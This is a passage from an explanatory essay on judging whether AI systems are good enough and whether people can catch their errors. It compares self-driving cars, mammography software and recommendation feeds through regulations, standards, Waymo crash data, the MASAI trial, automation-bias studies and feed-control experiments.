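A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it fits harm to teenagers better than the first. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these bans give the example of a game that analyses children's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to make them play compulsively. A feed could work similarly. But the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can control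 it.

I think the bans could reach an extreme feed, especially one for children, but not ordinary ranking by engagement. The Omnibus allows for such a case by making the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for enforcing the Act against AI systems in very large platforms. The starting point is the DSA's risk assessments and audits, and the staff who review them can ask the AI Office whether a ban applies. But the Commission has little financial reason to enforce a ban, which is harder than using the DSA, because the maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 6% under the DSA.

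### NIST's risk framework

Companies can also adopt voluntary standards written for any kind of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern (assigning responsibility for risks), map (working out who the system could affect), measure (assessing the risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them).

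One of the measurement steps is to choose measures for the most significant risks and document any risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. For the three systems, the record might look like this:

| | Measured | Documented as unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Injuries per million kilometres | How often it frightens cyclists without touching them |
| Cancer detector | Cancers found and false alarms | How many of those cancers would never have caused harm |
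| Feed | Clicks and viewing time | How many users later regret the time they spent |

The right-hand column shows the gap between the proxy and the true aim. But NIST doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the consequences of documenting a gap depend on the sector. A platform could note that it doesn't measure regret and keep ranking posts by viewing time. In the EU, a carmaker that admitted it had never tested how its system responds to cyclists would have trouble getting approval.

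Following the framework can still help a company in court. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it found the violation through its own review and substantially followed NIST's guidance or another recognised framework.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Unlike NIST's framework, it is designed for certification by outside auditors.

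The standard also requires organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A car company therefore has to consider pedestrians and cyclists in its assessment. The maker of a cancer detector should consider patients who wait longer because radiologists are busy with false alarms. A platform should consider people who don't use it but are affected by the political hostility it may increase. Companies have to consider these effects even if none of their customers complain.

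ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't determine how much extra risk a cyclist may bear to protect a passenger, or how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found. Certification covers an organisation's management, not the performance of its products, so one certified company's cancer detector could miss twice as many cancers as another's. Certification also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

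### IEEE 7000

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published IEEE 7000, a standard process for including ethical values in a system's design. The design team identifies the people the system could affect, finds out which values matter to them and ranks those values. It then turns the values into requirements and records which value each requirement comes from.

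If all three teams choose autonomy, the car might have to stop at the nearest safe place when a passenger asks to get out. A clinic using the cancer detector might have to be able to send a woman's images to two radiologists, without the software and without delay, if she asks. The feed might have to keep a user's choice of chronological order instead of switching back the next day. Engineers can build and test these requirements, which they can't do with "respect autonomy".

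Ranking the values is harder. If the nearest place to stop is a cycle lane, the passenger's wish conflicts with the safety of cyclists, and traffic law may forbid the stop whatever the designers prefer. If two radiologists are not available, the screening programme has to decide whether the woman's choice justifies a longer wait for others. In the feed, the user's choice may conflict with the company's advertising revenue. IEEE 7000 requires the team to discuss such conflicts and record the result, but the company makes the final decision unless the law settles the question.

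## What counts as proof that a system is good enough?

Proof that a system is good enough depends on what people compare it with. Waymo compares its cars with the people who drive in the same cities. Screening trials compare radiologists who use software with radiologists who don't. A platform usually compares its new feed with its old one. The methods differ too. Driving companies count crashes once the cars are on the road, while medical researchers can run a randomised trial first. Platforms run randomised tests all the time, but they mostly measure engagement.

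### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. That works out at about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck can hardly explain the gap, even though three is a small number. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three goes up to about nine, which would still be 84% fewer than 58.

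The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger cars in the counties where the taxis run, excluding freeways. Waymo then makes several adjustments, because a raw comparison would favor the taxis in some ways and human drivers in others.

One adjustment is for location. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 2. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should have a benchmark of 4.2, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo weights the human rates by area in this way.

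Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. People don't tell the police about roughly 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own to NHTSA, the federal regulator, so it raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. This favours the company, but not by much. The estimated reduction in these crashes is 82% with the correction and about 74% without it. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious injuries, so if people leave some of those unreported too, the 95% figure is an underestimate.

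The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate were calculated by dividing crashes by total miles.

The benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. Waymo also compares its software in simulations with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

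### Independent checks and criticism

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes in those years, so the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. Of the 736 crashes left across all companies, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% to the police.

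On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% depends partly on the researchers' idea of a reasonable person. Results also varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. But the injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, which show especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. No other company publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate how often its cars crash, and Waymo's record is not evidence about those cars.

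In January 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected objections from several researchers who were still unconvinced. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, pointed out that the taxis had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark partly answers this objection, but it also means that the result does not cover freeways.

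Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, noted that the taxis drive about half of their California miles with nobody on board to injure. Waymo has a good answer, which is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and those in its own cars have gone off in 95% fewer crashes than the benchmark.

Koopman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Waymo keeps changing its software but adds up the miles of every version. He thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. If a new version drove no better than people do, it might cause one serious crash in its first 5 million miles. The overall reduction in serious crashes would then slip from 95% to 93%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

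The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to Zipper that the cars endanger people about 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. That now looks right for injuries on city streets, especially after the IIHS study published six months later, but the critics still have a point about deaths.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet takes years to prove itself. Suppose the true rate is r deaths per mile and a fleet drives n miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is:

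P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

A death rate is hard to believe if it would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives r × n = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, or roughly one every 80 million miles. To rule out a rate that high, a fleet would have to drive 3 × 80 = 240 million miles without a death. For serious injuries, where the human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough.

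Waymo has driven more than 240 million miles. By January 2026, when its cars had driven about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, though Zipper notes that they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the American average. His arithmetic is right, but the result means very little, because average drivers would have had 1.6 deaths over that distance, and the difference between 2 and 1.6 is too small to distinguish from chance.

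With two deaths recorded, the bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, so the same proof would take about 500 million miles. Koopman has estimated that clear comparisons will need around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, and combines them with serious injuries. That is a sensible substitute as long as the share of its serious crashes that are fatal isn't unusually large.

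If a self-driving system's mileage count restarted after every major update, no version would drive far enough to establish its death rate. Evidence about deaths therefore has to come partly from other sources, such as the safety case and simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes.

### School buses and closed lanes

In the autumn of 2026, Waymo got into serious trouble over behaviour that its crash figures hardly register.

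American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 times when Waymo's cars failed to do so properly. One car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said it had installed the new software in all of them by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix.

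Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks on freeways. *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the company recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones at least 13 times. Waymo had already paused freeway rides, and it resumed them later in the year. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes another eight times. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

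California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

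On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The recall over closed lanes had no final remedy, so the company is keeping its taxis off freeways for now (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked the officer from view and there was a collision. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

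Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents. Even if there had been collisions, they wouldn't have affected the 95% figure, because the benchmark excludes freeways. The school bus violations happened on ordinary streets, which the benchmark covers, but driving past a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count.

A low crash rate is poor evidence that a car follows the rules other people depend on. A child gets off the bus and crosses because traffic is supposed to wait, and a road worker turns his back on the cars because there are cones between them. When a car ignores these rules, the child and the worker lose that protection, even if the car's sensors would probably have spotted them in time.

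Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. The association of state school transport directors estimated from a 2023 survey that American drivers did so more than 43 million times in a school year. Waymo's cars may well do it less often per bus they encounter. But a software fault can recur across the whole fleet, and this one apparently recurred after the fix.

It is also far easier to prove that a car obeys a rule than that it has a low death rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violations would show that the car's violation rate is below one in 1,000 encounters. A company could collect many of those encounters on a test track, with no children present, before releasing the update.

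### The MASAI trial

Medical researchers can avoid most of the arguments about benchmarks by choosing at random who gets the new system. The Swedish MASAI trial tested mammography software this way, assigning about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI. In the other, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and the radiologists could see the score and any suspicious spots the software had marked. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had nearly the same ages, risks and habits, so researchers didn't have to reweight the results by neighbourhood.

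| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, a large saving where radiologists are scarce. Given that saving, the trial only had to show that AI-supported screening was no worse for the women than screening without AI.

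The researchers tested this by counting interval cancers, which surface between screenings. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because finding more harmless tumours doesn't reduce it. The researchers decided beforehand that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so AI support passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

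Only 175 interval cancers occurred among the 106,000 women, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer and take longer to appear, and the trial has no result for them yet. The trial also used one country's screening programme and one company's software. The interval cancer results came out nearly five years after the trial began, and by then the company was selling newer versions. This problem is much like the one Koopman raised about Waymo.

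### A sepsis model that did worse in hospital

Many diagnostic systems reach patients without a trial like MASAI. Epic, whose software stores medical records for a large share of American hospitals, offered them a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds used it. In Epic's own tests, the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the illness higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

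In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis but still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before switching the model on.

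Epic released an overhauled version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it.

Antibiotic orders help explain how a model can look good on stored records but be of little use on a ward. Doctors order antibiotics and blood tests when they already suspect an infection. A model that uses those orders as data can predict sepsis quite well, but its predictions then reflect what the doctors already suspect. A second Michigan team examined this in *NEJM AI* in 2024, using the original model. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When the team used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%.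 For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

A fair test has to count only the predictions a system makes while a warning could still help. This is less of a problem for mammography software, because in screening it reads the images before anyone has made a diagnosis.

### Why A/B tests measure the proxy

Recommenders have no obvious human benchmark, because nobody knows what a competent and careful feed editor would have chosen for each of a hundred million people. Companies therefore compare a new ranking with the current one in an A/B test. They show the new ranking to a random sample of users, keep the old one for the rest, and see which group does better.

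This is an excellent experimental design, with random groups, as in MASAI, that are often much larger. But if a company builds a feed to maximise engagement and then judges it by viewing time and return visits, the test shows how well the feed achieves its proxy and can't show whether the proxy was a good one. The developers of the American care-management algorithm would have had the same problem if they had checked it only by how well it predicted costs.

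In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues described a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results during a test. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Judged by those two measures, the bug had improved Bing. Microsoft's researchers spotted the problem because they knew the results were bad. With a recommendation feed, there may be no such obvious sign that something is wrong.

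Companies also measure things other than engagement, such as users' answers to surveys, but they still have to decide which measure takes priority. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to recognise posts that users would consider "bad for the world", and had tested moving those posts down the feed. People saw fewer of them, but they also opened Facebook less often. Although the test had produced evidence of a benefit to users, the company then released a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.

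Short tests can mislead even a company that cares only about engagement. Meta's data scientists reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of Facebook at first but increased it after about a year. A two-week test would have led Meta to reject the change.

### What an independent trial would need

An independent trial would have to measure something other than engagement, such as sleep, mood or whether people still think a month later that their time was well spent. The researchers would need to name the main outcome in advance, because otherwise they or the platform could measure twenty outcomes and publish only the one that looked best.

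The baseline also has to stay the same throughout a test. When academics tested changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 election, Meta was also running emergency measures against misinformation. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the "normal" feed used for comparison was therefore unlike the usual one. Michael Wagner, whom the project had brought in as an outside observer, called the arrangement with Meta "independence by permission", because Meta's staff knew the data far better than the academics did and controlled access to it. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a right to some of that data, but no right to change users' feeds for an experiment.

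Size is the other obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 16 / d²

If a feed seriously harms only one teenager in 50, the average may fall by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that takes 16/0.0004 = 40,000 teenagers in each group, or 80,000 in all.

That assumes one teenager's feed doesn't affect another's, which is plainly false. Friends see each other's posts, and people learn to post whatever the ranking rewards. To catch those effects, researchers could give whole schools the same feed. But pupils at one school tend to resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information. With m pupils per school, and a share c of the variation lying between schools, the trial has to be larger by a factor of:

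1 + (m − 1) × c

If m is 500 and c is only 1%, the factor is about 6, and the trial needs 480,000 teenagers at 960 schools. Very few universities could organise that, but it would be a fairly small test for a large platform.

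## Can people catch and correct the system's mistakes?

Letting a driver grab the wheel or a radiologist overrule the software works as a safeguard only if the person has time to act, enough information to notice the mistake, the skill to do better and the authority to change the outcome. Drivers usually have little time. Radiologists have more, but the software's answer can affect what they see. People scrolling through a feed can't tell what the recommender has left out.

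### Taking back the wheel

Some cars drive themselves in limited conditions and let the driver watch a film, as long as they take over when the car signals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people respond more slowly when they are holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They respond faster when the situation is urgent or the alert uses sound or vibration.

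*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control from the car. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a group, a few drivers usually take far longer than the rest, so a car designed around the average would give them too little time.

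Experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over, which is 210 metres at 108 km/h. Some researchers consider that too short, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. But drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended times left an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, more than twice as long as drivers took to start steering or braking.

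Drivers need a time buffer when taking over because they can have their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a faster takeover isn't necessarily safer, so researchers also have to measure how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to others.

### Watching a car that usually copes

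With partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The car may not alert the driver to take over, because the software may not detect the problem. Watching is also dull, because the driver rarely has to intervene.

In a 2024 study by IIHS, the insurers' research body, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but the longer they used the system, the sooner they stopped paying attention after a warning ended. They had partly learned to satisfy the warning system, which measures a proxy for attention.

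NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. It set aside more than half, for reasons such as missing data or another party's fault. Top Class Actions breaks down the other 467. In 211, an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Those drivers may have failed to take over mainly because they thought the car was still steering, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

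These figures show that the driver was an unreliable backup, but they don't establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out the miles driven and the times a driver stepped in successfully. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do, and called the result a "critical safety gap" (Carrier Management, 2024).

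In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. It acknowledged in its filing that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it issued a software update meant to make the warnings more effective. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, listing 20 crashes. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Investigators later told Tesla they could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall, according to Fortune (2024).

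Better warnings are of limited help when the task itself is the problem. It would be more effective to stop Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for, or when a camera shows that the driver is looking away.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can contact a person in an office for help. At Waymo, the car sends this assistant video and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the assistant answers or suggests a route. The car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This avoids the danger of a remote driver always seeing the road slightly late, since a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second. But it also means the assistant can't prevent a sudden collision and can help only when the car is already stopped or can safely wait.

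The assistant can be wrong even when the car has time to wait for an answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant said no, and the car drove past while the lights were flashing, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The car was right to check, but the assistant's answer made the outcome worse.

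Remote assistance can also have too few staff to meet demand. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. If each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 assistants are kept busy. If a power cut raises that to six requests an hour, the company needs 150. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and cars stood still in the road.

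A radiologist's workload is easier to plan, because a hundred mammograms don't suddenly become urgent at the same moment.

### Seeing the software's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

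| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

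A small experiment published in July 2026 tested how incorrect AI suggestions affect people reading mammograms. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The set included 14 cancers that the software missed. The typical reader found 71% of these without the software but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less when using the software.

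False alarms had no such effect. When the software marked a harmless spot, readers were more likely to clear the woman correctly than when they read alone (39% against 21%). Readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but an unmarked image gives them no particular spot to check. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch errors should therefore worry more about the software's misses than its false alarms, and may want a lower decision threshold. But extra marks take time to check. Readers spent 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

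Two-thirds of the cases in this experiment were cancers, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening, and the researchers deliberately included many software errors. The results therefore show how people behave when the software is wrong, but not how much harm results in practice. In the MASAI trial, where radiologists saw the software's marks, interval cancers were no more common than usual.

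Still, a manufacturer that counts the radiologist as a safeguard shouldn't assume that the radiologist's reading is independent of the software's. If software misses 100 cancers like those in the experiment, a radiologist working separately would find 71 of them, and one who sees the software's output would find 39. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read every case first, which keeps their readings independent but gives up most of the time the software could save them. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the 2023 experiment, reports less time-consuming ideas from Dratsch, such as displaying the software's probability for each answer and teaching users how it reaches those answers.

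When a decision is urgent, even a sceptical doctor may not have time to check the software's advice. Under FDA guidance, the exemption of decision-support software from regulation as a medical device doesn't cover time-critical decisions. A doctor can look up why a program suggested a cholesterol drug, but a nurse who gets an alarm for a possible stroke has to act on it right away, so the evidence that the alarm works has to come from tests before release.

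### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who use software every day may also get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark suspected adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software but still did some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

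The fall was statistically significant, even after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. The study was not randomised, however, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed before and after. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because a tired or busy doctor who hurries will find less.

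A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, identified this as the only direct evidence that AI reduces doctors' skill. Two other studies have found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre that used the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection did not decline in the other rooms, but doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

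In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without the software, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, they counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
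| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was significant after adjustment. Neither group got significantly worse after losing the software.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both the Polish result and their own. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, so they may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. The habit could fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, doctors still know how to find adenomas, but they may look less carefully during the period when the hospital uses the software and relies on them to notice what it misses.

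Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 percentage points. If the software is unavailable for one examination in 20 and doctors then do 6 points worse, the average gain is still 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 6, or 7.3 points. The true gain would be smaller if doctors in the trials' control groups had already become less careful through using AI.

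### Reducing oversight in stages in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of review by physicians. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

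The system uses photographs of the face and answers to a fixed set of questions, and can choose only from approved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It is limited to adults, and doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

Loosening review as evidence builds is sensible, but 100 or 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the system makes a serious mistake for one patient in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that it makes none in the first 100 patients and about a 61% chance that it makes none in the first 500. By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious mistake would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

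Checking only a sample of prescriptions catches mistakes even more slowly. If the system later writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, makes a particular mistake in one of every 500, and a physician checks 50 a week, the physician would find the mistake about once every ten weeks, after about 20 patients had received the wrong cream. That may be acceptable for acne, because a patient who develops a rash can stop using the cream. Checking this rarely would be reckless for a drug that can cause permanent damage before anyone notices. Passing the acne pilot would therefore be weak evidence for extending the method to riskier prescriptions.

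The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system. The company's terms of service can't disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. But Utah can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

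### Do feed controls work?

Nobody reviews a feed before it loads, so only the user can catch a bad recommendation. Platforms offer buttons for rejecting recommendations, but two studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about how well these work.

In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what feedback, if any, the button sent to YouTube. Compared with sending no feedback, sending "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected videos, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

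In a 2024 study, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from its recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page, but it had little effect on the suggestions next to a video that was playing.

The results probably differ because the automated accounts rejected one topic repeatedly and did nothing else, while real people press a button occasionally and keep watching related videos. So the button can work, but it takes more effort than most people are likely to make. In a survey of 300 American adults by the same team, 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it, or just under half of the whole sample.

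Pressing a button may also fail to change the ranking. In the earlier example, post B scored 0.54 and post A 0.20. If pressing "Not interested" halved the score of posts like B, B would still come first with 0.27. The recommender would be treating a clear instruction from the user as one more piece of evidence about engagement. The European Commission found that TikTok's button stopped working after a while, which suggests that the effect of feedback can also wear off. EU users of the largest platforms can choose a feed without profiling, but that means giving up personalisation altogether instead of correcting it.

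Since late 2025, platforms have begun letting people describe what they want in words. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a tool that lists the topics a user seems to like and lets the user add or remove some. In February 2026, its sister network Threads launched "Dear Algo". A user posts a request, such as to see less about a television series, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. YouTube has tested a similar feature.

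These tools give users much better information than a row of buttons does, because users can see and correct what the platform has inferred about them. A request that expires after three days suits someone avoiding spoilers, but it is much less useful to someone recovering from an eating disorder, who would have to remember to repeat it, and so think about the subject, twice a week.

A research tool called Bonsai goes further and builds a whole feed from a written description. In a 2025 study, 15 users of the social network Bluesky used it to find new material and filter out toxic posts, but this took more effort than they were used to. A sample of 15 volunteers can't show how many ordinary users would make that effort. A larger test could copy Mozilla's method and include a control group whose requests change nothing, since people may feel more in control even when their feed hasn't changed.

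### When oversight helps and when it shifts blame

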